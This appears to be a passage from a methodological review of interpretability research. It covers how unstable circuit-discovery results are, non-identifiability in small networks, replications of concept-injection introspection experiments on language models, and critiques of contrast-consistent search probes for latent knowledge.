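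A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim with two parts: whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. This gives nine possible claims. The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, drawn at random, lead to different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of specifications, and n_c is the number that produce claim c. If six of ten specifications produced the claim that early layers were responsible, and the other four produced the claim that late layers were, F would be 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or about 0.53. With nine claims, F cannot be much higher than 0.89.

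The measured flip rate was 73.2%. The most common claim, a distributed circuit in early layers, came from 41.1% of the specifications, and the next most common, a sparse circuit in late layers, came from 28.5%. None of the six versions of the claim met Mahale's loosest standard for filing, which required 80% of specifications to agree. The coarsest version, which had only two possible answers, reached 72.9%. In the median pair of circuits, only 4% of the edges found in either circuit were in both.

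Agreeing on one choice in advance would still leave a high flip rate. Fixing the metric reduced the rate to 59.4%, and fixing any of the other choices left it above 70%. The seed had little effect.

### What circuit size does to the result

The threshold rule selected circuits of 10 to 10,000 edges, so many of the differences came from comparing small circuits with very large ones. The table shows the flip rate under different restrictions and, where Mahale reports it, the rate for random sets of edges of the same sizes.

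| Pairs compared | Content of the claim | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Layers and size | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Same metric | Layers and size | 59.4% | – |
| All | Layers only | 57.3% | – |
| Same number of edges | Layers and size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Same number of edges | Layers only | 27.1% | 38.2% |

In the first row, circuit discovery looks less consistent than picking edges at random. The comparison reverses when both circuits in a pair have the same number of edges. A random set of 1,000 or more edges touches every component in the model, so it always produces the same claim. Including these sets lowers the random flip rate when all sizes are pooled. Mahale therefore does not treat the pooled comparison as a finding, and concludes that discovered circuits carry information.

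The 27.1% figure is the one to use for the narrow question of where in the model the behaviour is located, but it too averages very different cases. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges produced the same claim, but they contain 15 to 31% of the graph, so they barely narrow down where the behaviour is. Mahale's results for each size imply that about 45% of pairs of same-size circuits with 2,000 edges or fewer led to different claims about layers and size.

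Mahale fixed the main measures and thresholds in advance, published the plan and drafted an abstract for each outcome, so that neither could be presented as a surprise. This prevented selective reporting but didn't guarantee that the planned measures were good. One planned test was whether claims differ more than the circuits' behaviour does. It passed on the pooled data but failed at six of the ten circuit sizes, and Mahale reports both results.

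The study has one author and covers one model and one task. Mahale registered a repetition on Pythia-160m but has not yet run it. The 52% of specifications without a circuit are spread unevenly across the four metrics. Only 13 of the 3,960 specifications using comprehensiveness had no circuit, compared with 78% of those using sufficiency, so comprehensiveness accounts for half of the remaining results instead of a quarter.

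The two conditions on a multiverse raise further doubts. A circuit is usually called sufficient if it can reproduce the behaviour by itself, and comprehensive if the model fails without it. A circuit could pass one test and fail the other, so two analysts who used different metrics may not have contradicted each other. That is a reason to prefer 59.4% to 73.2% even before considering size. The grid also weights every combination equally, although only the individual options come from published work. If most analysts used a few standard combinations, two of them would probably disagree less often than two random cells of the grid.

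### Different circuits, same computation?

Two circuits with few edges in common might still do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a simple copying task, in which a model should continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They made four versions of the task using words from different frequency bands, ranging from rare to very common, and a fifth version as a mixed control. They then extracted circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using ACDC, an algorithm that removes edges one at a time whenever doing so barely changes the output. Three repetitions of each version in each model gave 75 circuits.

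In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands overlapped by 37% on average, but two circuits from the same band overlapped by only 39%. Most of the difference between circuits from different bands was therefore noise in the extraction, so the low overlap is weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that edges appearing in only one band's circuits did nothing by themselves. When added to the edges shared by every band, they improved accuracy on other bands 81 to 97% as much as on the band they came from. In every model except the smallest, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy missing when only the universally shared edges were used. Copying activations from a run with rare words into a run with common ones, or the reverse, worked nearly as well as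 copying within a band.

To check that the test could detect circuits that are not interchangeable, the researchers built a positive control. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. Six of the ten models learned both rules and used separate components for them. In all six, the test detected the difference, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

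The circuits were only partly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits from more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits from rarer words being larger and containing most of the other circuits' edges. The asymmetry reversed in four of five models on a second task, subject–verb agreement, where circuits from rarer words were not consistently larger.

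If this result holds generally, Mahale's flip rate would measure which of many equivalent circuits the software happened to return. Mahale replies with a measure of behaviour. For each pair of circuits, he compared which examples they got right and found that they agreed on 60.3%. Some agreement is inevitable, since two circuits that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of examples even if their errors are unrelated. Cohen's kappa removes this part:

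κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.015, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

The reply is weaker than it looks, because many of his circuits performed the task poorly. Accuracy was about 51% at the smallest size. Circuits with ten edges make up a third of the 7,561, and if they mostly fail at the task, there is no reason to expect their failures to coincide. Kappa did stay below 0.05 at the larger sizes, where accuracy reached 95%. But circuits that accurate make few errors, and those errors could be unrelated even if the circuits share a mechanism that handles the other 95% of examples.

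The corresponding evidence in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* has the same weakness. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93% of examples. Their average accuracies were between 88 and 96%, so they would agree on about 79 to 92% of examples by chance. The case for a shared mechanism therefore depends on the transfer of edges and activations between conditions, which Mahale did not test.

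Bayat Makou and colleagues kept one discovery method and changed the words, while Mahale changed the method. The two studies also used different tasks and models. A direct test would take circuits from Mahale's grid that reproduce the behaviour well and check whether the edges unique to one circuit can replace those unique to another.

When researchers test a circuit alone, they also choose whether to keep only the selected edges or every outgoing edge of each selected component. Keeping every outgoing edge raised the accuracy of the universally shared edges by 22 to 85 percentage points, and it can make an incomplete circuit look nearly as good as the full one.

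### Instability from data and settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced some of this variation to differences between prompts. Most circuit methods score each edge by its effect on the output, average the scores over a dataset and keep the highest-scoring edges. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With the fast approximation that researchers normally use, it often exceeded the mean. Small changes in the data can therefore move many edges across the cut-off.

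They measured the consequences with a bootstrap, drawing 100 new datasets from the original by sampling examples with replacement and running the whole procedure on each. Across three models and three tasks, the resulting circuits overlapped by 56% on average, compared with 79% for newly generated datasets and 80% for paraphrased prompts. A bootstrap sample repeats some of the original examples and leaves out about 37% of them, which may explain why its overlap was the lowest.

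Changing the settings could have a larger effect. Méloux and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a task in which the model must complete a range of years with a later year. They varied how they averaged the scores and what they used to replace activations. One combination gave a circuit with 28 edges and another gave one with 10. The two circuits shared three edges, which is 8.6% of the distinct edges across both. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, so neither was preferable on accuracy.

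Their other extreme example is less informative. Two circuits for indirect object identification had an overlap of 7.1%, but they had only nine and six edges, with one edge in common. Most circuits for that task disagreed with the full model on 69% of inputs. Instability among circuits that don't reproduce the model's behaviour is a problem for the software, but it reveals little about how the model works.

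Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 80% across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Their own average falls well short. However, the standard applies to the list of edges, and the copying circuits from the largest Pythia model would also have failed it, even though they largely worked in place of one another. A claim that particular edges matter requires those edges to be stable, but for a claim about the type of computation, it would be more useful to know whether one circuit can replace another.

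### When several explanations fit perfectly

More data or better approximations would remove some of this instability, but even unlimited data would not remove non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations fit equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this in networks small enough to check every possibility.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They removed every possible combination of parts and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

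Working in the other direction, from algorithm to neurons, gave a similar result. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these algorithms have different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues searched a network for neurons that matched each step. They applied a strict causal test, requiring that changing the neurons always have the same effect as changing the step. Both algorithms passed, with a combined 159 perfect matches in different places in the same network.

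Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one valid reading of its circuits. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions.

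Results from networks this small may not apply to language models, where nobody can list every circuit. However, Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because several explanations in the small networks were often equally simple, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

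Whether a researcher needs a unique explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation can be useful if it predicts what the network will do or lets someone control it, and any of the perfect matches would meet that standard for XOR. But no number of test prompts would justify claiming that the network computes XOR by one algorithm instead of the other, because both fit perfectly.

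## A weak signal replicated and reread: models that report injected concepts

Several incompatible explanations can fit a toy network perfectly, and an experiment on much larger models has raised a similar problem. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude models can sometimes detect when a researcher has altered their activations. Other teams have since found similar behaviour in models with public weights. These teams disagree about what it means, and one has withdrawn part of its interpretation.

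### Injecting a concept and asking about it

The experiment is a form of steering. To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector to the activations from just before the question until the end of the answer.

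A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, reported detecting a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The order matters because a steered model tends to talk about the concept anyway and could infer from its own words that something is wrong. In one answer, Claude denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and then reversed the denial.

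Lindsey tested Claude Opus 4.1 with 50 randomly selected words. It succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. It made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also tested several less interesting explanations for the results.

| Possible explanation | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The vectors make the model say "yes" to anything | Inject them during unrelated questions that it normally answers "no" | No increase in "yes" |
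| Any disturbance has this effect | Inject random vectors | No detection until they were as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength, then 9 of 100 trials |
| The model says "yes" so that it can talk about the concept | Invite it to discuss any concept if it detects nothing | 18% of 50 trials, close to the original rate |
| The prompt suggests the answer | Ask only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" | "Yes" rose from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers hinted at the concept |

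The first three controls support Lindsey's interpretation. The last suggests that the effect depends heavily on telling the model what to look for.

### What choosing the best setting can explain

The 20% figure is the highest from a search over layers and strengths, so the winner's curse probably inflates it. If ten settings each had a true success rate of 12% and 50 trials, the best would score about 19% on average. Lindsey's comparison between models has a related bias. He subtracted each model's false-positive rate from its success rate at its best setting, but the search raises only the success rate, because trials without a vector don't involve choosing a layer or strength.

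Choosing the best setting cannot explain the existence of the effect. With no false positives in 100 trials, the true false-positive rate is at most about 3%, at 95% confidence. If injection made no difference, a setting with a 3% rate would produce ten or more successes in 50 trials about once in 500,000 attempts. Even a search over hundreds of settings would be very unlikely to find such a result. This rules out luck, but not other reasons why the vector might change the answer.

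In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) chose their injection setting on one set of concepts and tested it on another. They showed Google's Gemma 3 27B, which accepts images, a plain grey image while injecting a concept. The best of 35 combinations of layer and strength had a success rate of 38.0% on the 50 concepts used to choose it and 33.0% on 100 new ones. The standard error of the difference is about 8 points, so the drop is consistent with a modest winner's curse or none.

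The final test used new concepts but the same prompt. Removing a sentence that distinguished injected thoughts from the image reduced the success rate over all 150 concepts from 34.7% to 10.0%. Asking about the injection before the image reduced it to zero, as did using an introduction adapted from Lindsey's. The 33.0% is therefore a fair estimate for new concepts, but not for other reasonable prompts.

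### A replication with 821 concepts

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two of the largest open models. They used Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 more, and ran 61,575 injection trials on Qwen and 26,272 on Llama. They scored detection and naming separately.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to detect a thought, lowest and highest layer | 3.6% and 53.9% | 4.3% and 31.7% |
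| Named the right concept, lowest and highest layer | 1.3% and 13.9% | 0.7% and 12.9% |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong guesses | 74.8% | 21.3% |
| False positives in control runs | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

These rates exclude incoherent answers, which are common at high strengths. The ends of the Qwen range are also uncertain, because a later experiment in the paper gives detection rates of 19.0% to 36.6% between layers 20 and 80 for what appears to be the same condition.

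Lederman and Mahowald argue that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the models detect something unusual without identifying what it is. They reason that if a model had partial access to the concept, its wrong guesses should be related to that concept. Instead, Qwen guessed "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases.

The grading rules weaken this argument. The grader, another language model, had instructions to accept any word in the same "semantic neighborhood" as correct, so a guess of "cold" for "snow" would count as a success. The guesses marked wrong were therefore unrelated to the concept by definition. The models seldom named the right concept even under this lenient rule, which is stronger evidence.

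Three further experiments also separated detection from naming:

- They replaced the model's "Ok." before the question with the concept word, such as "Bread." In Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 points and detection by up to 11.4. There were still no false positives in the control runs.
- They stopped the injection at the end of the question. Qwen's detection rate barely changed, but at layers 50 to 90 its answers mentioned the concept much less often.
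- They recorded when each guess appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's answer, while correct ones came after about 43 words when the injection was at layer 35.

Together these results suggest that the model settles on "yes" early, and that continued steering often supplies the concept's name later. They don't explain why "apple" was the most common wrong guess for both Qwen and Llama. It may be a default answer for Qwen, which gives "apple" a 97% probability when asked to name a word, but Llama gives it only 0.01% for the same request.

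### Questions that should get a "no"

Lederman and Mahowald first checked for a general tendency to say "yes". They steered each model while asking 20 plain questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Few answers changed, although steering led Qwen to claim a special interest in fruit 22.7% of the time.

They then asked questions that more closely resembled the original. In the third-person control, the model read a conversation between a researcher and another AI model and had to judge whether someone had injected a thought into the other model. The conversation contained no evidence either way, so steering the model that read it should have made no difference. But at many layers, steered models said "yes" about the other model as often as about themselves. At those layers, a "yes" about the model itself is poor evidence that it detected anything.

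In Qwen, the difference between the two questions was greatest at layers 20 to 35 and strengths 5 and 6, so Lederman and Mahowald concentrated on those settings. Even there, steering produced strange claims. At layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen said in 29% of coherent answers that it could feel that it had hands. In 16.3% of coherent answers, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, a claim it never accepted without steering.

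The detection rate for injected thoughts at these settings was roughly 30 to 60%, higher than the rate of either false claim. Lederman and Mahowald interpret the difference as evidence of some real access to internal states. Plausibility could explain part of the difference instead because, as they note, a researcher can actually inject a thought into a language model but cannot give it hands. If steering made the model more willing to accept plausible suggestions, it would produce the same ordering without detecting anything.

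### Thirty control runs and a filter on the results

With zero false positives in n independent runs, the highest true rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This limit is 9.5% for Qwen's 30 control runs and 5.8% for Llama's 50. Detection rates of 53.9% and 31.7% are far above these limits, but the lowest rates, 3.6% and 4.3%, are below them, so the control runs cannot show that injection had any effect at those layers. Lederman and Mahowald also tested whether the average detection rate across layers was above zero. This is a weak test because a rate cannot be negative, and a comparison with the control runs would have been more informative.

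A few hundred more control runs could have lowered the upper limit on the false-alarm rate to about 1%, and would have added little work to the tens of thousands of injection trials. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran 972 controls and got three false alarms, which puts the true rate for their prompts below about 0.8%.

The sampling method may also have hidden a tendency towards false positives. Lederman and Mahowald used a common setting that samples only from the most likely next words, up to a combined probability of 80%. If a model gave "no" a probability of 85%, this method would choose "no" every time. The comparison with the injection trials is fair because they used the same setting, but a model could produce no false positives and still give "yes" a substantial probability.

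The choice of strengths affects the Llama results. Lederman and Mahowald tried nine strengths, from 3 to 11, but their main results use only 7 to 10. They included a strength only if at least 5% of answers stayed coherent at every layer and the detection rate reached 25% at the best layer. Strengths 3 to 6 failed the second condition, and the results for those strengths are in an appendix.

Llama's detection rates are therefore averages over strengths selected partly for high detection. That selection is reasonable for studying what the model guesses once it claims to detect something, but the averages overstate how often Llama detects injections over the full range of strengths. A filter based only on coherence would have excluded garbled text without favouring a positive result. The paper states its rule and reports the excluded results, so readers can see the effect of the choice.

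### The "direct access" reading

In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald drew a stronger conclusion from the third-person control. At early layers, Qwen answered "yes" much more often about itself than about the other model. They took this as evidence of direct access, meaning that the model's answer came from its own state instead of being inferred from the text.

The two prompts also differed in length, because the third-person version contained a whole conversation. To test whether length mattered, the experimenters wrote long prompts in which the conversation was with the model itself, and asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into it. Detection at early layers fell to about the same level as in the third-person version, whereas it should have stayed high if direct access explained the original difference. Asking the model to answer from its "current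 internals" did not restore detection.

Lederman and Mahowald also tried the reverse, a short prompt about another model called "Chat". Qwen said "yes" about the other model far more often than with the long prompt, though often still less than it did about itself. This difference offers some support for direct access. But because the results were so sensitive to the prompt, and the short version used an unfamiliar chat format, they were no longer confident in that interpretation.

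The conclusion would still fail even if every detection rate in the original comparison were accurate. The new control also weakens the argument for concentrating on layers 20 to 35, since the low third-person rates there may be due to prompt length. The questions about hands and the cow don't have this problem, because those prompts were about as short as the original prompt.

### Removing the vector before asking

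In the main experiments by Lindsey and by Lederman and Mahowald, the vector was still active while the model answered, so it could have pushed the answer directly. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed a fixed opening exchange, then switched off the injection before asking the model about it. The model had stored its intermediate results for the opening exchange, as language models normally do. The text was identical with and without injection, so any change in the answer had to come from those stored results.

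They measured the probability of "yes" directly instead of sampling answers. With a plain prompt, injecting a concept raised it only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document arguing that models can introspect, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

Over 16 prompts, nine concepts and ten versions of each vector, injecting concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 21.1 percentage points, while random vectors of the same length raised it by 0.24. With one prompt, random vectors raised it by 10.9 points and concept vectors by 45.1. That prompt alone would add 0.68 points to the random-vector average, so random vectors must have slightly lowered the probability on average across the other 15.

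A random vector may disturb a model less than a concept vector of the same length, because its direction may have little effect on later layers. The random vectors show that the size of the change isn't enough to explain the effect, but they don't rule out a general anomaly detector that responds to any change in a direction the model uses.

The results again depended heavily on the prompt. The table gives the average of two accuracies, one for trials with an injection and one for trials without, so guessing would score 50%.

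| Prompt | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate description of the injection | 50.1% | 55% | 75.2% |
| The same, with the document on introspection | 69.6% | 88.6% | 37.9% |

The document helped both Qwen models but led Llama to say "yes" on 97% of trials without an injection. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen scored 84% when the same document was paired with a false description saying that the researcher had fine-tuned the weights. A model that recognised how the researchers had altered it should not have done better with the wrong explanation.

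When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues described the injection accurately, answers to control questions with clear factual answers shifted by less than 0.2 points. Answers to questions based on common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions they shifted more than answers to the question about injection. Injection may therefore have a general effect on uncertain answers. When the researchers injected a vector taken from a misaligned model, answers to ambiguous control questions shifted by 16.6 points on average and answers to the question about injection by only 2.0, so the researchers did not count this as detection.

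### A circuit behind the "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the components responsible for detection in Gemma 3 27B. Lindsey is a co-author, so this is not a fully independent replication. They got their best results by injecting at layer 37 of 62, the same layer that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues later selected in their own search.

Macar and colleagues identified two groups of internal features. "Gate" features are most active when there is no injection and push the model towards "no". "Evidence carriers", concentrated in earlier layers, become more active as the injection gets stronger and suppress the gates. Resetting the gates to their normal values while keeping the injected vector in place reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from a run with an injection into a run without one made the model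 report detecting a thought up to 25.1% of the time.

The evidence for the earlier part of the circuit is weaker. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and removing the highest-ranked ones reduced detection only modestly.

Many gate features also respond to text before or within negative answers to questions. The circuit may therefore make the model say "no" by default, and an injection may weaken that default. This would explain why the answers the model is unsure of shift most, while other parts of the model could keep factual answers fixed. Macar and colleagues describe an earlier test by Godet on Mistral-22B, in which steering shifted answers to the question about injection and to "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" by similar amounts. Godet also found above-chance detection on a task that didn't involve "yes" or "no", so a bias towards "yes" cannot explain all the results.

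Another experiment by Macar and colleagues is evidence against the simplest form of that bias. If detection depended on a single direction that promotes "yes", a vector and its opposite could not both trigger it. They took pairs of concepts that the model often detected and injected the difference between their vectors in each direction. In 23.3% of the pairs, both directions triggered detection.

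Detection also depends on the model's training. Before chat training, Gemma reported detecting a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and about 40% of trials with one. In OLMo, an open model with published checkpoints, the ability to tell the two kinds of trial apart first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. A detection rate therefore depends on how readily a model reports an injection, as well as how sensitive it is to one, so Claude's rate of about 20% doesn't show how much information about the injection was available inside the model.

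### Naming the concept

Detection and naming seem to use partly separate mechanisms. Macar and colleagues started Gemma's answer with a claim to have detected a thought and had the model name the concept. Resetting the gates reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%, a much smaller drop than for detection.

A correct name is weak evidence of detection, because steering makes the concept more likely to appear in any text. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues measured this effect by injecting the same vectors but asking Gemma only for the first word that came to mind. Gemma gave the exact concept in 3.3% of trials, compared with 31.3% when the question was about injected thoughts. Ordinary steering could explain this difference only if it worked much better with one prompt than the other. That is possible, because the probability that Qwen names "apple" ranges from 97% to about 2% across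 similar requests for a word, and the first-word test used only one wording.

Gemma was the only one of their six models to beat the steering baseline. Qwen3-VL-8B reported an injection in 61.3% of concept trials, 9.3% of random-vector trials and no trials without an injection. But it named the exact concept in only 3.3%, below its steering baseline of 8.7%. Qwen's results fit Lederman and Mahowald's content-agnostic account, but Gemma's do not, at least with the prompt that worked best. Even Gemma often attributed the concept to the wrong source. It reported the injected object as being in the grey image in 22.7% of trials, and its success rate fell from 34.7% to 2.7% when the image contained a real object.

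Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the vector and then gave the model a multiple-choice test. The model had to choose the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list, so a tendency to say "cats" wouldn't help it choose the right number. They took its answer from the layer near the end of the network where the information was strongest, because that information faded before the final output. Their figures imply that, with the introspection document, the model averaged about 30% accuracy across the nine concepts, compared with 11% for guessing.

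Most of that success came from "programming" and "truth", which the model identified 99.7% and 95.6% of the time. It also chose "programming" in 43% of trials across all concepts, much as Qwen3-235B defaulted to "apple". It almost never identified "cats" or "bread". The best of the 24 prompts yielded 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17, and detection under that prompt was near chance.

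Lederman and Mahowald object that such results show only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. The evidence therefore supports two claims: that information about the concept survives in the model, and that at least one model can report it more often than steering alone seems to explain. It doesn't support the claim that models have a general ability to name injected concepts.

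### Injected or merely unusual?

Detection is the best supported of the three claims. Independent teams have found that injecting a concept makes several models more likely to report an injection, often with few or no false positives. Differences in prompting may explain the failures to replicate. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection in one study, whereas Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found weak detection with a plain prompt and 79 to 94% accuracy when they added any of their documents.

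It is less clear what the models detect. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in the usual experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. To separate the two, they added a condition in which they used a prompt instead of an injected vector, telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

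Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B both passed the usual test, but they also frequently reported an injection when only the prompt had changed. The models then had to choose among three answers: no intervention, a change to the text, or a change to the activations. Llama performed near chance and chose "activations" too often, while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also largely passed the usual test and failed the three-answer test.

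Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that a manipulative prompt also changes a model's internal state, so a model could have access to that state and still be wrong about what changed it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel concede a similar point. Their result therefore counts against the claim that these models recognise interventions on their activations, but it cannot show that the models lack access to their internal states.

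A stronger form of introspection would require the model to represent facts about its own states, such as "my normal processing has changed". Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue that accuracy in detecting injections can never establish by itself that a model does this. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large could detect injections reliably without representing any such fact. Lindsey included such a representation in his definition of introspection and acknowledged that he had not demonstrated it directly.

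Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel also reexamined another kind of evidence for introspection. In a 2025 study, Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups by a language model's activations, showed the model labelled examples, and asked it to label new ones. They treated success as a sign that the model could monitor its activations. In the reexamination, however, a simple classifier that saw only the input embeddings, before the model had processed the sentences, did as well as the model or better. When the researchers defined the groups by a probe trained on shuffled labels, so that the groups no longer matched the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

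Concept injection avoids this problem when the text is the same on every trial, because the model then needs its internal state to answer correctly. The remaining dispute is partly about terminology. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues use "introspection" for any accurate report that depends on internal states and could not be made by an outsider from the text alone. They also offer "concept-specific intervention reporting" as another name for their result. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that open models "seem able to introspect" even if they detect only an anomaly. The circuit in Gemma fits either description, since a detector that only switched off a default "no" in response to unusual activations would have the same parts.

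## Disputes in which a second team reread the result

Lederman and Mahowald withdrew their claim of direct access because of a control they had run themselves. In three other disputes, a different team challenged the result, accepting most of the numbers but interpreting them differently. The first dispute concerns a method for finding what a model knows, and the second a method for locating features by patching. The main exchanges in both took place between 2022 and 2024, although newer papers have revisited them. The third concerns small networks that learned to multiply the elements of a group.

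### Finding knowledge without labels

Marks and Tegmark trained their truth probes on statements that people had labelled true or false. Nobody can supply those labels for facts that only the model has learned. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels.

It starts from a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and makes two texts from it, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". The researcher records the activations for both and subtracts the average of each group, so that the probe cannot simply read the last word. The probe then gives each text a probability p of being true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

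L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could meet that condition by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Burns and colleagues argued that truth has this structure and that few other features in a language model are likely to share it.

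"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" reported tests of contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets. Across the five models that had not trained on most of the datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment to balance their answers, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. In one model, a preface of wrongly answered questions reduced the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not reduce the accuracy of CCS. This could mean that the model's output concealed knowledge, but a footnote reports that a preface with correct answers had a similar effect, so the model may only have been reacting to an unusual prompt.

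### Any feature can satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out knowledge. Let h be any property of a question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether it has an odd number of letters, and take the probe

p(x⁺) = h, p(x⁻) = 1 − h.

The first term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. This probe therefore has a perfect loss, although its output shows only whether the number of letters is odd.

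A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any set of questions, replacing p with 1 − p for both texts of each pair reverses the probe's answers but leaves its loss unchanged, once a small correction makes the confidence term treat 0 and 1 alike. Therefore, for any classification of the questions, every probe has a counterpart that produces that classification with the same loss.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these proofs don't show that training would find such a probe, or that the probe could be linear. The original claim was about the features language models actually have, not every possible function, so the proofs don't directly contradict it, and the experiments matter more.

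In their simplest experiment, Farquhar and colleagues took film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" and added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half and "Shed" to the rest. They trained 50 probes from different random starts on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes classified sentiment with 50% accuracy, which is chance, and many of them separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss out of ten, but that rule gives no reason to prefer a sentiment probe over a "Banana" probe.

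A probe that detected only "Banana" would have a high loss, because both texts in a pair end in the same word and would get the same probability. The successful probes must have detected a combination, such as "positive" with "Shed" or "negative" with "Banana". Few people would have listed that combination in advance as something the probes might detect instead of truth.

A more realistic version described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might only have detected whether the label matched the word in Alice's opinion. A subtler test used a prompt in which Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. Almost half the CCS probes then gave her answer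 for those texts, although they did relatively well on other topics.

The random words had less effect on a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times to have a clear effect on it. The evidence that sentiment was still readable is uneven. A probe trained with labels did well throughout, but Farquhar and colleagues scored it on its own training data, so its high scores could reflect overfitting. Their plots are more convincing, since the reviews still separate by sentiment within the "Banana" and "Shed" groups.

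Burns had already offered a defence in a 2022 essay, which Farquhar and colleagues summarise. Burns accepts that some other features will behave like truth, but expects so few that a researcher could list them all and identify the model's own knowledge. Neither side counted these features, but Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

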